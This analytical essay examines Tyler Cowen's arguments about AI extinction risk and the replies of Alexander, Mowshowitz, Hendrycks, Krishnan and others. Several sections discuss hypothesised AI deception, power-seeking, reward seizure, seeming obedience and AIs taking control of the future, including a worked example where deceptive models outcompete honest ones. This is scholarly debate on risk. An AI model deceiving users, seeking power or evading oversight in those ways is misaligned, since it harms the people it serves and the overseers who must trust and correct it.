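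Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason like Cowen, praised the statement as "a genuinely well-written, careful sentence". He noted that cutting a small risk in half also counts as "mitigating" it, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can sign. He also thought the comparison with both pandemics and nuclear war covered a wide range of outcomes. Mowshowitz disagreed about the range, because the word "extinction" is not ambiguous about the outcome, but he agreed that the risk need not be high to be worth reducing. The drawback of careful wording is that the statement can be no stronger than its least worried important signatory will accept.

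The list of signatories could also be weaker evidence than it looked. Schneier explained afterwards that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". He wrote on Schneier on Security that he expected to see any new security risks "coming long before they get here". If a security expert could sign without paying much attention to the key word, the list is imperfect evidence of how many people agreed with it.

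Astronomers sometimes warn first and plan later, contrary to what Cowen imagined. In January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network announced that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a slightly more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The network gave the odds and the regions at risk, and left the question of deflection to a separate group of space agencies. Further observations soon ruled out the impact. The signatories, however, had no agreed way to estimate the risk from AI, whereas the astronomers could calculate an orbit and show their work.

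Some people who wanted AI policy shared part of Cowen's impatience. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted, Yo Shavit told those gloating over the headlines that "getting attention isn't the hard part", and that the hard part was assembling coalitions for measures such as audits, legal liability and reports on the largest training runs. A week after the statement, the center endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, which focuses on present harms, to make developers liable for damage and to let people override an AI's decisions.

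The leading signatories moved in this direction too. In May 2024, Hinton, Bengio and other researchers called in *Science* for a shift "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", as quoted by Semafor. Both men also signed the 2025 statement, which called for the prohibition to stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. That statement is almost as short as the 2023 one, so a brief statement with many signatories can contain a demand. However, none of the heads of the three companies signed it.

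### Pandemics and nuclear war

Cowen also disliked the comparison with "other societal-scale risks". He doubted that mentioning pandemics and nuclear war would galvanise anyone, though he did not deny that both were important. After well over a million deaths from Covid, he wrote, the United States was still not remotely prepared for the next pandemic. He asked, "Why lump your cause in with a political stinker?" People feared nuclear war more than before, he wrote, but it was hardly a major political issue.

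The signatories had written about what should be a priority, and a danger can deserve more attention than it gets. Mowshowitz read the statement as hinting that governments were also doing too little about pandemics and nuclear war, and he strongly agreed. His reading defends the logic of comparing AI to these risks but doesn't address the politics of doing so.

This complaint is also hard to reconcile with Cowen's worry about national security. If the danger of nuclear war doesn't move politicians, it is unclear why talk of extinction would bring in the defence establishment. He could answer that voters ignore such dangers while security officials think about them as part of their job. But then a warning can influence policy without rousing the public, and the comparison matters less than he supposed.

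### Backlash and T-shirts

Governments' first response was closer to assent than backlash. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He said that he had raised AI safety at the G7 and would raise it again on a visit to the United States. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was not binding, but the United States and China both signed it despite their security rivalry.

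The Center for AI Safety also saw a change of tone in the White House. A few months earlier, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre had laughed at a question about extinction. As evidence of the change, the center cited a national research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" of artificial general intelligence. But the administration had published that plan on May 23, a week before the statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it.

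Many countries and officials missed the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker wrote that the movement towards a global agreement was "faltering". In a column that The Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as "the month that the AI safety movement died". He thought the real work of making AI safe was only beginning. He wanted companies to build the systems, offer them to users and improve them along the way, much as societies had dealt with the problems of the printing press case by case.

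This does not quite vindicate his forecast. He had given no date for the backlash and no way to measure it. In 2024 he said the movement had probably peaked in March 2023, with the pause letter, so by his own account the decline began before the statement appeared. He also declared the movement over too early, since two years later American officials were asking to examine new models before release.

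Cowen also predicted, half as a joke, that capitalism would package and commodify existential risk from AI, as it had climate change, and that slogans about AI safety would soon appear on T-shirts, some perhaps made by AIs. The packaging did begin quickly. A 2023 article was titled *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, and in 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they used the book to argue for an international halt to the most advanced AI research, so they were still seeking political action while selling the idea.

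### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 Cowen signed a short public statement himself. Four economists organised it: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on July 13 with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates.

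The signatories argued that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They saw risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

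Within days the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Tabarrok signed too. The economist David Henderson thought "steer" sounded a lot like government control and was somewhat disappointed in Cowen, and more so in Tabarrok, whom he considered more market-oriented.

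Cowen does not seem to have published a reason for signing. Job losses are unlikely to have been the main one, since Fortune's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) had reported two months earlier that he did not think mass unemployment was the biggest problem. Two days after the release, he recorded the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), in which he and Acemoglu, a fellow signatory, discussed what "pro-worker AI" means.

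Cowen's old complaint about missing recommendations applies to the statement almost word for word. Axios credited the breadth of the list of signatories to a text that was "tight and vague". The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion that he refused to sign because he wanted to know "exactly what the actions are". Smith also warned that if the organisers later published specific policies, people would associate the original signatories with them, a danger Cowen had not mentioned in 2023.

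Smith thought he could guess those policies from Acemoglu's involvement. Acemoglu has long wanted to redirect AI towards helping workers, and he had said that he helped revise the text and could not have signed the first version. Smith considered redirecting AI in this way close to impossible. Hinton, for example, had predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them.

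DeLong (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, reprinted Smith's post and compared the statement to a joke from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. But he was not sure he would have refused to sign, because the statement seemed "such a slender thing". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* offers a different ending, in which leaders build the capacity to respond quickly to problems instead of steering the technology in advance. In his May 2024 column, Cowen had recommended something closer to this ending than to the text he signed.

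Some of his other objections partly carry over. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Cowen sits on an advisory board there. But the signatories had described AI as an opportunity as well as a risk, so there was little reason to ask why they didn't stop. Their list of professors and technology executives presumably still has too few car dealers, although it was harder to mistake for a left-wing project. The text compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which most people remember as having made the world richer, and does not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war.

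Cowen could reasonably say that vagueness matters less here. People who warn of extinction look helpless if they propose nothing, but asking for more study is a sensible first step for people who expect an economic upheaval of unknown shape. But the text also asks for guardrails, and he signed it without knowing what they would be. He probably accepted the vagueness because he believed the claim. If so, his disbelief in extinction may have mattered more to the 2023 column than his brief aside about it suggests.

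## Replies to the way Cowen argued about AI risk

Cowen had explained that disbelief in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology like AI, so a forecast of doom should not impress anyone very much. The Free Press reprinted the post as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* in the week Hinton left Google, about two weeks before the hearing. Safety writers were already arguing with Cowen about the post when the extinction column came out.

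### Radical uncertainty

Cowen wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", safe under American power and without truly radical technological change, and that AI was about to burst it. He compared AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He argued that nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of these effects, and that anyone replaying history would still keep the press. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered extinction a distant possibility, but thought the same of every other future. He also thought that long arguments make people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how everything blows up than how a complicated world holds together.

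Cowen himself raised an obvious objection, asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground, since the calm period was ending anyway, and that the real choice was whether people would gain something from the disruption. He added that if America waited, China might build the technology instead. He still supported work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

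Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but that would not be a reason to assume we would be fine.

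Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's case, so he considered three possible readings. Cowen might have meant that the base rate is about zero because new inventions have never wiped out humanity, though one could equally put it at about 100 percent because more intelligent human species have always replaced earlier ones. The second reading was that an unproven danger counts as zero, which was how some doctors had reasoned about whether the new coronavirus spread between people. The third was that extinction was only one of a great many possible outcomes.

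The last reading is the closest to what Cowen wrote, but it is wrong because uncertainty about the details doesn't make the total risk small. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, each with a 1 percent chance. Every specific scenario is then unlikely, as Cowen said. If everyone dies in one of them, the risk of extinction is 1 percent. If everyone dies in 30 of them, it is 30 percent, although no single scenario has become any likelier. Someone who can't tell which of these two cases is right, and gives them equal weight, should put the risk at 15.5 percent. One can also make the risk look smaller just by splitting the good futures into more scenarios and treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

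Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He wrote that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. But a person who knows nothing about AI would then have to give 50 percent each to extinction, a golden age and something in between, which adds up to 150 percent. He did not use this rule for his own estimate of 33 percent, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot.

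Mowshowitz went through Cowen's post almost line by line. He thought people could often foresee the broad result of a change without foreseeing the details. Someone watching early humans master fire might have guessed that they would come to dominate the Earth, and he read the myth of Prometheus as roughly that kind of prediction. He made a similarly broad forecast about AI, that if people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself and pursue goals, it will probably take control of the future somehow. Of the 100 futures in the example, he would count most as bad and say that the good ones need the special explanation.

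That is a better reply than the starship example, because it gives a reason why a large share of futures would be bad. He weakened it by adding that most possible minds, and most possible arrangements of matter, would be worthless by human standards. Developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds, so this is the kind of counting Alexander had objected to.

Cowen answered Alexander within days, in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He called himself a big fan but said the essay was "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote". He complained that Alexander had ignored China and the point that "this is all happening anyway". He said Alexander had also left out Knightian uncertainty and Friedrich Hayek, who doubted that anyone could foresee the results of a complex social order. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, such as a spin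 of a roulette wheel, from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. Cowen added that researchers could not do much more for safety until they saw more of the progress.

Part of Cowen's complaint was fair. Alexander had quoted the passage on uncertainty and then the conclusion, that "we should take the plunge", but skipped the passages in between about the plane, the end of the calm and China. Cowen's appeal to Knight is weaker. If nobody can attach odds to the future of AI, that undermines Alexander's 33 percent, but it also undermines Cowen's description of extinction as "distant" and his prediction, in the same post, that the good from radical technological change would considerably outweigh the bad.

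Cowen's strongest answer is that AI is coming anyway. Mowshowitz illustrated this with figures he did not endorse, a 50 percent chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 percent chance if China builds it. If those are the only choices, America should go ahead, and Mowshowitz allowed that this might be so. But he refused to treat the 50 percent as "undefined and therefore almost zero". A country that took the figure seriously would work enormously hard to lower it and look much harder for a third choice, such as a deal with China. Cowen's answer is about what to do, and it would hold whether the danger was large or small.

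Cowen argued that nobody could turn back, citing what he described as remarkably little panic in Washington about advanced AI and writing that the Consumer Product Safety Commission was not going to ban chatbots. The Commerce Department's brief action against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that he was wrong about what Washington might do but largely right that AI development would continue.

Cowen also criticised the other side's reasoning in that post for where it led. Yudkowsky had just written that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Cowen thought that if an abstract argument consistently ends in a call for violence, its premises may need "a rather radical reexamination". That is a reason to check the argument again. But rejecting the airstrikes does not refute the claim that AI is very dangerous, since one can believe that claim and still think bombing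 data centres would make things worse.

Alexander replied again and linked to the whole exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, noting that part of the dispute was whether he had misunderstood Cowen.

### The demand for a model

Cowen announced his EconTalk interview in May, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, and repeated the programme's summary of his view, that people worried about AI risk needed to make a more convincing case. In April, when he wrote about a paper by Hendrycks, he had already described the kind of case he wanted.

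In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Companies and armies compete, so they will tend to adopt whichever systems give them an advantage. Hendrycks feared that these systems would deceive people and seek power.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen called Hendrycks a serious person and said he genuinely did not understand why Hendrycks saw so much force in his own paper. Economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models, so why was there none here, when Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 percent? Cowen disliked the examples too. One was a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them, and another was a story about cobras in India that he thought was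 probably false. He wanted a model with two assumptions:

- People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. For a while, at least, AIs will evolve to please us.
- People can offer AIs contracts, as an employer does. If an AI doesn't mind risk, the contract can in theory leave it with all the gains from extra effort, and it will work as hard as an owner would. If it dislikes risk, it will want something closer to a fixed wage and will shirk somewhat. If it shirks altogether, people will stop investing in it.

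He also asked how well tested a model should be before the head of a safety organisation publicly announces such a figure. "In the meantime, may I talk you down to 79% chance of doom?" he wrote.

Cowen's request for a model was reasonable, because writing one would have forced Hendrycks to say how much ruthlessness buyers want, which matters a great deal to his argument. But the request fits awkwardly with Cowen's post of the week before, since equations won't help if nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Cowen could reply that he claimed no figure himself and was holding Hendrycks to the standard that a figure of 80 percent requires.

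His assumptions also prove less than he implied. Suppose 1 AI in 100 deceives its users in a way that makes it seem more helpful, and in each round of new models people copy it 10 percent more often than the honest ones. After 49 rounds the deceivers outnumber the rest, although everyone has chosen the AI that pleased them most. If users could spot the deception and avoided it, the deceivers would die out. Contracts have the same weakness, because an employer can pay only for work it can check. An AI that could seize its reward would also have no need to do the work.

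In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) modelled profit-maximising firms that use AI to make both goods and more AI. A machine that diverts production towards machines can then displace one that serves consumers. Unless the machines are perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome under competition cuts human consumption "down to catastrophic levels". Marginal Revolution (2023) had posted the abstract of an earlier version in October. Cowen had asked for a model of this kind, and the result was closer to Hendrycks's fears than to Cowen's hopes. The model is not a forecast, since real machines may be transparent enough and real firms can respond in ways it leaves out. It also gives no support to any particular number, such as 80 percent.

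The philosophers Boudry and Friederich defended something like Cowen's view in *The Selfish Machine*. They argued that people plan which AIs to build, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and need not end up with selfish ones even in a ruthless market. But they agreed with Hendrycks that "feral" AIs, which reproduce without human supervision, could be a grave danger. They and Hendrycks therefore disagree largely about whether people will keep control of how AIs are selected.

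Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) still described the pressures on AI as "relatively benign", with the one major caveat that armies want to kill people and will pay for models that do it well. The post offered the value armies place on obedience as reassurance, since it would leave evil or mistaken humans as the real risk. The caveat is sizeable, and Hendrycks had counted armies among the main sources of the pressure. The reassurance also assumes that a general can tell an obedient model from one that only seems obedient.

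### Krishnan's chain of probabilities

Bill Benzon, a regular reader, commented under Cowen's post on Hendrycks and reprinted the comment on his own blog as *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023). Marginal Revolution's comment threads are not available, so it is unclear whether Cowen or Tabarrok answered anyone there. One reader says Cowen almost never does.

Benzon pointed Cowen to an equation that Rohit Krishnan had published the previous December in *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. Krishnan modelled it on the Drake equation of 1961, which multiplies a series of guesses to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. To get the chance of a "scary AI", Krishnan multiplied nine probabilities: that the AI is really intelligent, has goals of its own, can act in the world, is uncontrollable, is unique, has an alien morality, improves itself,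 deceives people and develops fast.

A reader who thinks each of the nine steps is more likely than not can still get a very small total by multiplying their probabilities. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the total is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 percent. At 80 percent each it is 13 percent, and at 90 percent each it is 39 percent.

Multiplying the factors is only right if they are independent, as Krishnan assumed, and they probably aren't. For example, there could be two equally likely worlds, one where AI research stalls and each factor has a 10 percent chance, and one where it succeeds and each has a 90 percent chance. Averaged over both worlds, every factor is still at 50 percent, but the chance of getting all nine is about 19 percent, roughly a hundred times higher than if the factors were independent. Krishnan's answer to this was to estimate each factor with the others in mind. In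 the example, once we know that the first factor holds, we are probably in the world where research succeeded, so the second should get 82 percent instead of 50. This method gives the right result, but few people estimating nine factors will follow it.

Some of the factors may not be necessary. Many dangerous AIs are not obviously safer than one, and a disaster could happen slowly. Removing uniqueness, self-improvement and speed raises the result from 0.2 percent to 1.6 percent.

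Krishnan's own total was well below most other estimates. Yet he had started out thinking that safety concerns seemed silly, and writing down the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to them. His equation isn't the model Cowen wanted, because nobody in it chooses which AIs to build or buy. In March, Cowen had made fun of nine-part arguments and claimed that the longer people argue, the more pessimistic they become. Krishnan's equation counts against that claim, because it has nine parts and each one makes doom look less likely.

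Benzon put no numbers into the equation. He called the debate "epistemic theater" and compared fear of AI to the millennial movements that have often predicted the end of the world. He thought people could safely disregard the claims if they came from millennialists. But a group that resembles a cult can still be right about AI, and Benzon did not show that this one was wrong. His better argument was that spending time on AI doom leaves less for pandemics, Taiwan and preventing nuclear war.

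### The Dial of Progress

By June, Mowshowitz had stopped trying to make sense of Cowen's arguments one at a time. In his essay "The Dial of Progress", he considered the extinction column alongside a long defence of AI by the investor Marc Andreessen, and found the arguments in both "bizarrely poor". He considered both men highly intelligent and was confident that they meant well, so he wondered why they had written like this.

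His theory was that they thought public debate in 2023 could not handle nuance, so that people could effectively only turn a single dial for progress up or down. The summary for EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), in which Mowshowitz discussed the essay with Russ Roberts, described the assumption as having to be "either pro-technological progress or against it". Somebody who wants more houses, power stations and new medicines would then have a reason to play down the danger of AI, because admitting it would turn the dial down for everything else.

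Mowshowitz did not accept the choice himself. He had written in March that he agreed with Cowen about nearly every other technology and wanted far fewer obstacles to building things. He made an exception for AI because he thought it would be more than a tool.

The best evidence for the theory in Cowen's own writing is in the March post, where he asked what kind of civilisation "turns away from the challenge of dealing with more…intelligence". That question makes AI a test of a society's general confidence. But much of what Cowen did fits the theory badly. He paid for alignment research, said he was not in general opposed to an international agency, and wanted some existing regulators to do more. In 2026 he signed a statement calling for guardrails.

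Readers discussed other explanations in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. One thought it more likely that Cowen and Andreessen had decided on their conclusions before looking closely at the arguments. Another suspected that Cowen was trying to keep his influence while pushing people worried about AI to find better talking points, and pointed out that he had shown plenty of nuance on immigration. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, objected that in that case Cowen's advice should be usable, and recruiting car dealers was not. The same commenter added that Cowen was more direct in person, and far more helpful.

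Hanson corrected Mowshowitz's essay, which had said that Hanson wanted as much progress as possible and expected human extinction to follow. Hanson expected our descendants to change a great deal, perhaps into machines, but he did not think "extinction" was the right word for this, just as it was not the right word for what happened to our ancestors of a million years ago. Mowshowitz apologised and rewrote the passage. Hanson said openly that he preferred this future to the alternative, so his position, at least, did not need to be explained by hidden reasons.

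A theory of why someone argues badly doesn't show that the arguments are bad, and it is hard for that person to rebut. There is no known public reply from Cowen to the essay. One reader urged Mowshowitz to contact Cowen privately, and another answered that anyone could email Cowen, who read everything and almost always wrote back.
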